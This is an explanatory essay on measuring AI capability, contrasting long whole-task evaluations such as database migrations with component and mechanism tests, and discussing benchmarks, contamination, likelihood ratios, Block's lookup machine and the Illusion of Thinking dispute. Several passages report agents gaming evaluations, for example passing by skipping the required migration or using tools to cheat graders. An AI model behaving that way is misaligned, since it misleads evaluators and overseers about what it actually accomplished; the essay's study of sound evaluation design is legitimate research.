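# Measuring AI capability with long, realistic, unseen tasks instead of tests of separate skills

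## Whole-task tests and component tests

Capability evaluation, which tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, takes two broad forms. In a whole-task test, also known as an end-to-end test, evaluators give the system a complete piece of work and judge the final result. In a component test, they measure one skill or one stage of the work on its own. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers run both kinds, and the two can give quite different impressions of the same system.

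Suppose a company wants to move its customer records and invoices from an Oracle database to PostgreSQL, a free alternative. Somebody has to recreate the tables, copy the data, rewrite the small programs that run inside the database, and change the application code that reads and writes the records. In a whole-task test, evaluators give an AI system a copy of the database and the code, a description of what the company wants, and some hours to work, then check whether the company's software runs correctly on PostgreSQL. They could also test the component skills separately. A quiz on Oracle's and PostgreSQL's versions of SQL, the database query language, would test recall of code. Putting the steps of a migration into a workable order would test planning, and finding one relevant line in several hundred pages of documentation would test memory for long text. Small requests that each require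 one command with the right settings would test tool use.

Much of a migration is repetitive, and the difficulty lies in keeping the pieces consistent. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) describes the work as many units that are similar in structure and depend on one another. Each database dialect also has quirks that a fluent translation can distort without anyone noticing. Oracle, for instance, treats an empty piece of text as a missing value, while PostgreSQL keeps the two apart, so a query for customers without a middle name may run without error after the move and return a different list. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) contrast a hundred independent renames with a migration that runs from the database's structure through storage and programming interface to the client software. The migration may have fewer stages, but each has to build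 on the last. Even the client end can be a project of its own. *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration* (2025) deals only with moving Python applications from version 1 to version 2 of SQLAlchemy, a library that connects programs to databases.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to a whole job. AI systems had between 6 and 30 hours to move each of 20 real open-source projects to another programming language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the software does. An audit first checked whether the old technology was gone. The result then had to pass every one of several thousand checks, and finally six other AI systems spent an hour each looking for differences the checks had missed. Of 520 attempts, 28 passed all three stages. In 30 attempts the system preserved the software's behaviour by skipping the migration,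 and in 252 it did the migration but broke something. The standard is very strict, since one failed check means a score of zero. Of the 340 attempts that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed them all. The models date from the summer of 2026, and stronger ones have followed.

### Models, agents and graders

Here, a model is a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Its abilities come from the web pages, books, code and practice problems its developer trained it on. An agent is a model together with the prompts, tools, memory and software that let it act over many steps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, gives a similar definition in its guide for evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According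 to the guide, an agent uses tools, makes successive decisions in a loop, and works out for itself how to reach a goal.

A score therefore measures the model and the surrounding software together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. The same model may complete the migration with one set of tools and fail with another. For this reason, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the settings, auxiliary tools and computing budget in its description of an evaluation.

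A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a common scoring rule, so that systems can be compared. Each attempt at a task is a trial. A grader, which can be automatic tests, another model or a human expert, decides whether the attempt succeeded. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the record of what an agent did, from the outcome, which is the state of things when it stops. A flight-booking agent may report that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Similarly, the migration has failed if the invoices have lost their dates, even if the agent reports success.

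A held-out task is one whose content and solution were not in the system's training data and cannot be looked up during the test. Contamination occurs when test tasks or their answers leak into the training data or into material the agent can access, and it may raise the score above what the system would get on fresh tasks. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk. The US standards agency NIST does this in a testing programme it announced in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers have no access to the test data, which at first cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. A held-out task can still involve familiar subjects. Any large model's training data include a good deal about PostgreSQL, as does a human engineer's education, but this company's database and the finished migration must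 be new to the model.

### Capability, performance and propensity

Capability means what a system would reliably do on a kind of task if someone set it up to try. Performance in a single trial can be worse or better than the system's capability. An agent that could do the migration may fail because the connection to the test server dropped, and a weaker one may succeed once through a lucky guess about an ambiguous column. Repeating the trial helps show how reliable an agent is. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). How much consistency matters depends on the use. A company whose engineers can check the result may need just one good migration out of several attempts, whereas a firm that sells migrations to hundreds of clients needs the agent to succeed every time.

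The result also depends on elicitation, the work evaluators put into prompts, tools, budget and sometimes further training to bring out what a model can do. NAAIMES warns that a test with too little elicitation misses abilities that the model does not display under default settings. Elicitation can also overfit, or fit the particular test too closely, and so misstate the model's capability.

Researchers measure inclination separately, as propensity. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. An agent able to migrate the database might refuse to touch personal data, or stop before deleting the old tables and wait for permission. Its failure to finish would then be weak evidence about its skill with databases. In practice, scores reflect both capability and propensity.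 *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, and predictably so, when their propensities differed. One of these propensities was the tendency to answer without the necessary information. Romero and colleagues add that it mattered on benchmarks where half of the questions can't be answered from the accompanying passage.

### From question sets to agent tasks

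Early tests of language models mostly consisted of a prompt, a response and a rule for scoring it. These question sets are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they became saturated, meaning that the leading models all scored so high that the tests no longer separated them. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took unusually long to saturate. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) counted it as clearly saturated, along with many of the older tests in science, mathematics and coding.

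High marks on test questions had turned out to be a poor guide to how well AI did ordinary computer work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published by the research organisation METR in March 2025, reported that models outperformed experts on most exam-style problems, yet the best agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill work such as that of a remote executive assistant. METR's researchers thought that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step, and they proposed measuring agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. If they were right, tests of single steps would overstate how well agents did whole tasks. The observation explains why testing changed, but agents have improved a great deal since then, so it does not describe those of late 2026.

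Evaluators turned to agent tasks, in which a model works with tools over many rounds of action and feedback on problems such as debugging software. Scores on these tests are now nearing the maximum too. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported faults in popular Python projects, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. Component tests can also saturate. In some, evaluators fill a model's context window (the text it can take in at one time) with data and see whether it can keep track of many threads at once, often without tools. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos reached 80% on such a test, where earlier scores had stayed below 40%.

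### Five levels of evaluation

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, arrange the methods along a gradient with five levels, from single questions to long tasks in real settings. In the essay version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues give examples and weaknesses for each. Every level has a counterpart for the database migration:

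| Level | Examples | The migration at this level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | MMLU, GPQA | Which PostgreSQL data type should replace Oracle's DATE? | People rarely use models by asking multiple-choice questions |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | Write a migration plan, which a judge then rates | Covers one exchange or a few |
| Agent benchmark, outcome only | SWE-bench, WebArena | Migrate a copy of the database on an isolated machine; automatic tests check the result | No information on how the agent got there |
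| Agent benchmark with log analysis | METR's time-horizon tests | The same, but evaluators also study the record for errors and shortcuts | The setting is still artificial and the tasks predefined |
| Open-world evaluation | An AI-run office shop, a C compiler written by agents | Migrate a working company's live database, with staff to consult | Hard to repeat, and hard to compare across agents |

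Open-world evaluations typically take place among real users or services, involve work that would take a person days or weeks, and cover one or a few tasks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and the evaluators study the logs closely instead of computing a single average. No single feature determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Kapoor and colleagues include the C compiler, although the agents built it on an isolated system. In their own first experiment, an agent published an iPhone app under daily supervision.

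Kapoor and colleagues argue for open-world evaluations, at the upper end of the gradient, because benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. If a task is precise enough to score automatically, developers can also train towards it, which can raise scores more than ability. An agent can also fail because of a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, when it could have done everything else. But open-world evaluations are expensive. The C compiler took about $20,000 in computing charges, and nobody will repeat an experiment like that hundreds of times to get a reliable average. Kapoor and colleagues therefore present these evaluations as a complement to benchmarks.

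A test is a component test when it covers only part of the work the evaluators care about. This means the division between whole-task and component tests does not match the gradient. A single question may be the whole job for a help desk that answers one enquiry at a time, while an agent benchmark could consist only of file searches.

### What a finished migration would show

Suppose the agent finishes the migration and the company's software works. What does this show about the agent's chances with the next database, or with other long jobs? Would the company have learned more from separate scores for recall, planning, memory and tool use?

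Peng and colleagues distinguish deployment benchmarks, which show whether the complete system succeeds under realistic budgets and rules, from diagnostic benchmarks, which use controlled comparisons to explain its behaviour. They regard both as legitimate but complain that people often draw diagnoses from deployment results that cannot support them. NAAIMES similarly advises evaluators to identify the sub-components of whatever they measure and to test these separately, or at least to keep them from confounding the result. Epoch AI defends reasoning tests by arguing that agents still fail at some end-to-end tasks, and that one possible cause is that they cannot reason through a problem along the way. These are good reasons to use component tests to explain a failure, but they give much less support to replacing whole-task tests with them when a company wants to know whether the agent can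 do the job.

Success on a test better supports a wider conclusion when the tasks are unseen, long, realistic and varied. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* distinguishes getting better at unseen migrations from retrieving similar examples, copying reference solutions or using more computation. Counting steps is an awkward way to define length, because repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead defines long-horizon tasks as those whose outcome depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering over repeated interactions. A realistic test resembles the conditions under which people will use the system. Varied tasks make it less likely that a result depends on the peculiarities of one database.

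The grading also has to be correct. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found that agents can use their tools to cheat on evaluations, and a migration task is easy to cheat on. If the grader only compares the software's behaviour before and after, an agent that leaves Oracle in place and changes nothing gets full marks. This is why Hong and colleagues needed a separate audit.

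## The argument from completing a task to having a capability

When an agent completes an unfamiliar database migration, evaluators may conclude that it can migrate databases. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence because it includes databases the agent hasn't worked on. Employers and teachers drew similar conclusions from trial tasks and projects long before language models existed, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a machine that talks like a person must be intelligent. How strongly a completed task supports a conclusion depends on the exact conclusion and on facts about the task, the system and the grading.

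### What the conclusion asserts

Philosophers often explain ability with a conditional, so that being able to swim a length means you would swim it if you tried. The idea goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, and it applies to AI with some changes. On the conditional account of capability, a system can do a kind of task if there are working conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the prompt, the tools, the time limit and how the software picks each word from the model's predictions.

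A system has a capability if it can reliably complete the task under at least one set of good working conditions, so a failure with a poor prompt or a missing tool is weak evidence against the capability. The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that emitted random characters would produce a perfect migration script given enough attempts, but nobody would say that it could migrate databases. Any numerical claim about a capability has to state the success rate.

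Trying is harder to define for a neural network. On this account, an output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task, whether or not effort or intention is involved. Evaluators can often check this by changing the input. If they change a price column in the Oracle database from two decimal places to four, the new PostgreSQL table should change too. If they only rename the folder that holds the files, the table should stay the same. An agent that fails either check is probably doing something else that happened to give the right result. The runs in SWE Refactor Bench that kept the software working by skipping the migration would fail this kind of check, because an agent that leaves everything alone would produce the same output if the instructions named a different target technology.

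This condition also rules out success that depends on memorised answers. A system that had memorised the finished database migrations of twenty companies would succeed reliably on those twenty, but it would fail on a new company's migration, or on one of the twenty with a few columns changed. It would be good enough for an employer who only ever needed those twenty jobs, but it would not be able to migrate databases in general. A claim about capability therefore always concerns some range of tasks, and evaluators should specify that range.

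Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can usually still do what it refuses to do, since an unusual prompt or a little further training brings the behaviour back. If the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try, most people would say it had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Accounts that define human ability as succeeding if one tried face the same counterexample. The counterexample matters little here, because an agent that has finished a migration was evidently able to attempt one.

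A capability in this sense is different from a mechanism, the internal process that produces the behaviour. Suppose two agents both finish the migration. One works out an order for all the tables before it starts, while the other moves tables as it comes across them and repairs each broken reference when a check fails. An evaluator who sees only the finished databases can conclude that each agent kept the tables consistent, but not that either has a plan of the whole job stored inside it. Removing the checks would reveal the difference, because the second agent could no longer identify what to repair. That is a reason to state the working conditions along with the capability, but it doesn't make the second agent's success any less real.

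### What has to be true

The argument from finishing a task to having a capability has five premises:

- No system can do the task without the capability, or without something that does the same job.
- The system had no answer to copy.
- The task has so many dependent steps that luck or a narrow trick is unlikely to be enough.
- The tasks vary in the ways that future tasks will vary.
- The success was real.

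The more general the capability that evaluators infer from a task, the harder it is to show that the task requires it. If they conclude that the agent can do migrations of this size and type, they have little to show, because the test was such a migration. If they conclude that the agent can plan, they need a reason to think that no system could finish without planning. The customer's request may have already listed the tables in a workable order. A conversion program on the test machine may have done nearly all the translation, or the database may have contained none of the small stored programs that make migrations difficult. Even if the order of the tables did matter, the agent might have found a workable one by trial and error.

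Inferring a capability from a completed task assumes that the model had no answer to copy. This is false if even one usable answer is within reach. The answer can come from contamination, or from a second agent or an engineer who supplies the difficult part. In either case, the success mostly reflects somebody else's ability.

Short tests are especially vulnerable to narrow tricks. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that three simple rules could largely account for its success. One rule was to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples in which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did much worse. A crude rule can often succeed when each question has only two or three possible answers. In a migration, it has to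 produce a correct table, then a correct program that uses the table, then application code that calls the program, and an early mistake damages what comes later. But length helps only if the steps depend on one another and call for different things, unlike a thousand edits that can all be made with the same search-and-replace.

Variety matters because the conclusion covers tasks the agent hasn't done. Ten databases that one contractor built from the same template, with different column names, are nearly the same database. An agent could handle all ten and still fail on a hospital's records with dates in four formats and undocumented codes. The premise can also fail less obviously, when the tasks cover different subjects but are equally tidy.

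Finally, the record of success may be wrong. The grader may not check the part that broke, or may accept a migration that silently rounded the invoice amounts. Someone may have restarted the agent at a critical point and left this out of the write-up. Care about the other premises can't make up for a grader that passes bad work.

### An example with numbers

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under two explanations. Suppose an agent either is capable and finishes migrations of this type half the time, or relies on shortcuts that work at some stages and not at others. If the migration has ten independent stages and the shortcuts get through each with probability 0.7, the shortcut agent finishes the whole job with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. Real agents may not behave like this simple product. A capable agent is 0.5/0.028 times as likely to finish, so one success favours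 capability by about 18 to 1. For three successes on independent tasks, the ratios multiply to about 5,500 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the answers leaked, and that a shortcut agent with the answers always succeeds. Its chance of finishing one migration rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 0.077, so one success favours capability by only 6.5 to 1. If three tasks each have an independent 5% chance of having leaked, three successes still favour capability by about 276 to 1. But test tasks often sit in the same folder or appear in the same paper, so that one leak exposes them all. The shortcut agent then completes all three with probability just over 0.05, and the capable agent, which succeeds half the time, with probability 0.125, so three successes favour capability by only 2.5 to 1.

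Three successes are therefore weaker evidence than one, because an agent with the answers never fails, while an agent that works without them and succeeds half the time usually fails at least once in three attempts. A perfect record on hard tasks is partly a reason to suspect a leak. The example assumes that the capable agent does not use leaked answers. If it does, the figures rise to about 6.8 to 1 for one success and 3.4 to 1 for three, but the conclusion changes little.

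Making the tasks longer raises the ratio only up to a limit set by the chance of a leak. If a capable agent succeeds with probability p, shortcuts get through each of n stages with probability q, and the chance of a leak is c, the ratio for one success is p / (c + (1 − c) × qⁿ). Adding stages makes qⁿ smaller but leaves c unchanged, and an agent with the finished script succeeds however many stages there are, so the ratio can never exceed p/c. With these numbers the limit is 0.5/0.05, or 10 to 1. Doubling the length to twenty stages would raise the ratio from 18 to more than 600 with no chance of a leak, but only from 6.5 to 9.9 with a 5% chance, assuming the capable agent still succeeds half the time on a job twice as long. The only way past the limit is to make a leak less likely, as the following figures for ten-stage tasks show.

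| Chance of a leak | One success | Three successes, if one leak covers all three | Limit for one success at any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 to 1 | 5,500 to 1 | None |
| 0.1% | 17 to 1 | 122 to 1 | 500 to 1 |
| 1% | 13 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| 5% | 6.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The same limit applies to any way of passing that doesn't get harder as the task gets longer, because length only protects against errors that accumulate. A 5% chance that the grader accepts whatever the agent hands in has much the same effect as a 5% chance of a leak. So does a single trick that gets the agent through every stage at once for some family of databases.

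The probability that the agent is capable depends on both the ratio and what the evaluators believed beforehand. If they thought capability ten times less likely than shortcuts, a ratio of 18 raises the probability of capability to about 64%, and a ratio of 6.5 raises it to only about 39%. Failures are also evidence, but weaker than successes. Leaving leaks aside, a shortcut agent fails 97% of the time and a capable one 50%, so one failure favours shortcuts by about 2 to 1. Three successes and three failures on six different tasks would still favour capability by about 750 to 1. This calculation is only valid if all the failures are reported. If a developer runs a shortcut agent on 25 migrations and publishes only the best result, there is about an even chance that the published result will be a success.

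The example becomes less clear-cut if the agent can retry. Suppose the test machine reports when a stage has failed and allows three attempts at each. If the shortcuts work 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, the agent passes a stage with probability 0.973 and all ten with probability 0.76. The "shortcut" agent now does better than the capable one. If it does as well on new and varied databases, the conditional account implies that it can do migrations, as long as it gets a report when a stage has failed. The evaluators would then have been wrong to treat the shortcuts as an alternative to capability, because they would be a workable method.

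### Signs and samples

Personnel psychologists have faced a similar problem in assessing job applicants. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes how Wernimont and Campbell complained in 1968 that employers used tests as "signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways", when they could have used them as "samples of the characteristic behavior of individuals". A reasoning test is a sign, since an applicant's score matters because of a theory that connects reasoning to the job. An hour of typing is a sample of a typist's work, and it needs less theory because it is the job on a small scale. Wernimont and Campbell advised employers to look through an applicant's past work for examples of the behaviour the job requires, and to set a work sample or simulation if they found none. Asher and Sciarrino suggested in 1974 that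 a test predicts better when its parts correspond point by point to the parts of the job.

Whole-task tests of AI are samples in this sense, and most component tests are signs. But a sample also relies on the assumption that behaviour is consistent. A typist who takes a typing test is the same person when they start work, but an AI agent stays the same only until someone changes the model, the prompts or the tools, which developers often do.

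Samples of work have predicted job performance only slightly better than one kind of sign, tests of general mental ability. Psychologists measure this with a validity coefficient, the correlation between scores on a selection test and later performance at work, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. From 1998 onwards, the standard figures were 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for ability tests. Researchers had corrected both upwards because employers only learn how well the people they hired perform, and if they hired the high scorers, the missing low scorers make the test look less useful than it is. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), found that this correction was too large, because many of the underlying studies had tested people who were already in the job and whom the employer hadn't chosen with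 that test. Their revised averages were 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for ability tests. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, did best with 0.42. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, the professional society for this field, presents this as a challenge to fifty years of research.

Some psychologists think that the revision goes too far and depends on too many judgement calls, at least for mental ability. Sackett and several co-authors discussed the reactions in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* and urged employers to consider how much validity varies between settings as well as the average. On either set of figures, though, work samples are only slightly ahead, which weakens the case for judging a test solely by its resemblance to the job.

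It weakens the argument here less than it seems to, because the studies related an hour or two of work to performance in a whole job, which supervisors usually rate and which depends on effort, attendance and getting on with colleagues. A work sample could test somebody's typing very well but predict their manager's rating a year later only moderately well. Ability tests also benefit because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Evaluators can't learn from studies of job applicants whether this is also true of AI systems.

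Educational testing had a similar debate when schools began to replace multiple-choice papers with essays, experiments and portfolios. In *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*, the psychologist Samuel Messick (1994) writes that assessors are sometimes interested in the quality of a performance itself, but more often use it to assess knowledge, skill or some other attribute. These two purposes correspond to two ways of designing a test. In task-centred assessment, the designers begin with a piece of work worth doing and judge how well people do it. In construct-centred assessment, they begin with the attribute (the construct), ask what behaviour would reveal it, and only then look for tasks that bring out that behaviour.

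A company that needs its database moved cares about the performance itself, so a task-centred test suits it. A researcher who uses the same migration to show that agents can plan is asking a construct-centred question and needs more evidence. Messick named two ways such a test can go wrong. It may leave out part of the attribute (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may vary for unrelated reasons (construct-irrelevant variance). A migration test in which the order of the tables never matters would underrepresent planning. If half the agents failed because the server dropped their connection, much of the variance in scores would be irrelevant to planning.

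Supporters of the new performance tests in schools called them "authentic" and "direct". Messick took "authentic" as a claim that the test leaves out nothing important, and "direct" as a claim that it adds nothing irrelevant. Both claims need evidence, however lifelike the task, and so does the description of an AI test as "realistic". Messick also thought it misguided to praise performance tests for avoiding separate skills and abstract problems, since these have a legitimate place in teaching.

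### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block raised a more radical doubt about whether the right behaviour could ever be enough for intelligence. He was criticising the view, inspired by the Turing test, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) asks the reader to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out those in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It continues this way for the hour.

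The machine would give sensible replies to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues instead, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

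Block writes that the machine would have the capacity to produce sensible replies whatever the judge typed, but he thinks this capacity is insufficient for intelligence. He defines capacity much as the conditional account does, so that somebody who is paralysed or unwilling to answer still has it. Similarly, a machine that stored a correct migration for every possible database would be able to migrate databases, though it might not understand anything about them. Block's argument therefore counts against inferring intelligence or any particular mechanism from success, but not against inferring capability.

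Block's other cases support the same conclusion. He describes Martians who behave just as people do but process information quite differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He also imagines a computer that works out someone's replies by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and suspects that it isn't thinking at all. Behaviour alone can't distinguish the person, the Martian and the computer, but an evaluator who wants to know what a system can get done doesn't need to tell them apart.

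The full table can't physically exist. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which would make 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different conversations of a hundred sentences, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is a fair reply to a definition, but evaluators are asking about systems that somebody has built, so physical possibility matters a great deal to them. A smaller table that covered only the tasks in the test would be more of a threat.

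The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a conversation physics would let a memorising machine sustain. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) starts from an estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits and generously rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰. Each additional bit of conversation doubles the size of the machine's table of responses, so even this much storage runs out after about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so this is some 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also allows for the time that signals take to cross such an enormous machine, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds. A table of migrations has the same problem. If databases differed in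 only 300 independent yes-or-no respects, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible databases.

Shieber's treatment of luck is similar to the likelihood ratio. He counts a machine as having a general capacity if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, including those that nobody tries. A machine below that threshold has about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of passing three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen tests. This result holds only if the testers choose their tests at random from the whole range they want to reach a conclusion about. Nobody has drawn a random sample of all the world's migrations, so the figure is an ideal to compare real tests with.

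A system can lack the ability it seems to have and still be physically possible. Block mentions a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. This takes almost no storage, and Shieber concedes that a machine could pass a Turing test in the same way, by acting as the judge in another test and relaying the replies. An agent also relies on others' ability when it finds a finished migration online or forwards the difficult parts to a stronger model. If the stronger model is one of its permitted tools and will be available on the next job, the agent and its tools together have the capability. Otherwise, the test has measured a capability that the company won't get when it uses the agent.

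Block also suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking up on key words. He expects such tricks only to delay the point at which the machine becomes impossibly large, but thinks the delay might be long enough for the machine to match human conversation. Shieber's calculation doesn't apply to this machine, because it doesn't store every reply. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports a common response to a similar argument by John Searle, that a program small enough to exist could pass the test only if it had representations of abstract concepts and some capacity for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds the response very interesting but takes no position on whether it settles which programs have minds. He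 also sees little prospect of proving how much time or memory a program needs to pass.

Today's language models are much closer to the hybrid than to the full table. They have memorised some text and can also produce text that nobody has written, and a score doesn't show how much of it came from memory. Evaluators can only find out by setting tasks on which stored answers and narrow tricks would fail. A system that keeps completing new database migrations, which differ in the ways real ones do, can migrate databases even if it relies on a collection of narrow tricks.

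## Tests built around a hypothesised mechanism

Researchers can learn little from a finished migration about the process that produced it. Some therefore start from a mechanism that they think a kind of work requires, such as planning ahead or learning from mistakes, and build a small test that a system should pass only if it has that mechanism. Psychologists have long studied people and animals in this way. If a system fails the test, researchers may conclude that it can't do the larger work, without giving it that work to try.

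### How a mechanism test works

Suppose a researcher believes that migrating a database with several hundred interconnected tables requires planning. A real migration also tests many other skills, so the researcher writes a puzzle to isolate planning. The model receives the names of thirty tables and a list of which tables must exist before which others, and has to put them in a workable order. The researcher invents the names so that the model can't rely on its memory of a known database. The model gets only one attempt and can't run code, which prevents it from using trial and error or having a program sort the list. The researcher then compares its score with controls, such as random guessing and the model's score on copying an equally long list. If the model copies well but orders the tables no better than chance, the researcher infers that it can't plan.

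Each conclusion drawn from such a test needs its own assumption. Solving the puzzle doesn't show that a model can plan unless the puzzle requires planning. Nor does failing show that it can't plan, if something else in the puzzle is hard for the model. To conclude that the model can't migrate databases, the researcher must also assume that migrations require planning. An agent that completed a migration by moving tables as it found them and repairing each broken reference would disprove this. Blocking shortcuts can also add new difficulties. Invented names prevent recall, but the model may then fail because it has to keep thirty unfamiliar words apart.

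In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested whether language models can keep combining familiar steps into longer chains on problems unlike their training data, which they call out-of-distribution (OOD) reasoning. They argue that ordinary problems are poor tests of this because a model may have memorised part of the solution or found a shallower route to it, so they took unusual care to guard against such shortcuts.

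The problem uses a hidden formula made of many terms. Each term is on when certain variables all equal 1, and the formula gives 1 if an odd number of terms are on and 0 otherwise. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, each with the formula's result, and has to name the next term. To do so, it must work out what the known terms contribute to each row, cancel their effect, and find the pattern that remains.

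The terms are random, so the known ones give no clue to the next. Koplow and colleagues also wrote control programs that could use only the data, only the known terms, or only part of the information. With 31 or more known terms these programs all failed, while a program with all the information still succeeded. There are 220 possible answers, so a guess is right less than half a percent of the time. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with and without a tool for running code:

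| Known terms | Sol without code | Sol with code | Opus without code | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

In a further experiment, Koplow and colleagues showed two smaller models a working program and its output but didn't let them run it. Accuracy on the next step was at most 0.4%. The calculation involves 255 known terms and 32 rows, or about 8,000 combinations, and a few errors can spoil the answer. Koplow and colleagues attribute the failures to this burden of calculation, since the models already had the method and all the information they needed. A programmer would also write a program to solve this problem. The experiment is good evidence about models without tools, but an agent migrating a database will be able to run code.

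### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute over a mechanism test began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They asked whether reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had learned to solve problems in general or were matching patterns from their training. Because mathematics benchmarks may have leaked into the training data, they chose four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules.

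In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold discs along the way. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never rest on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move, and the researchers analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size.

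On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, but beyond some point every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs (31 moves), while reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution procedure made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

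Lawsen (2025) pointed out in a reply dated 10 June, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, also argued that long lists of moves risked exceeding the models' output limits, and that a model sometimes cut its answer short because of the length, and said so. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, they were very accurate, though there were few trials.

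Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They reply that output limits can't explain the collapse, because the models make mistakes long before reaching those limits. With eight discs, the first error typically comes around move 40 of 255, and with ten, it comes within the first 100 or so of about 1,000 moves. Lawsen's corrected estimate supports them, since a list of moves would fill 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) only at 12 or 13 discs.

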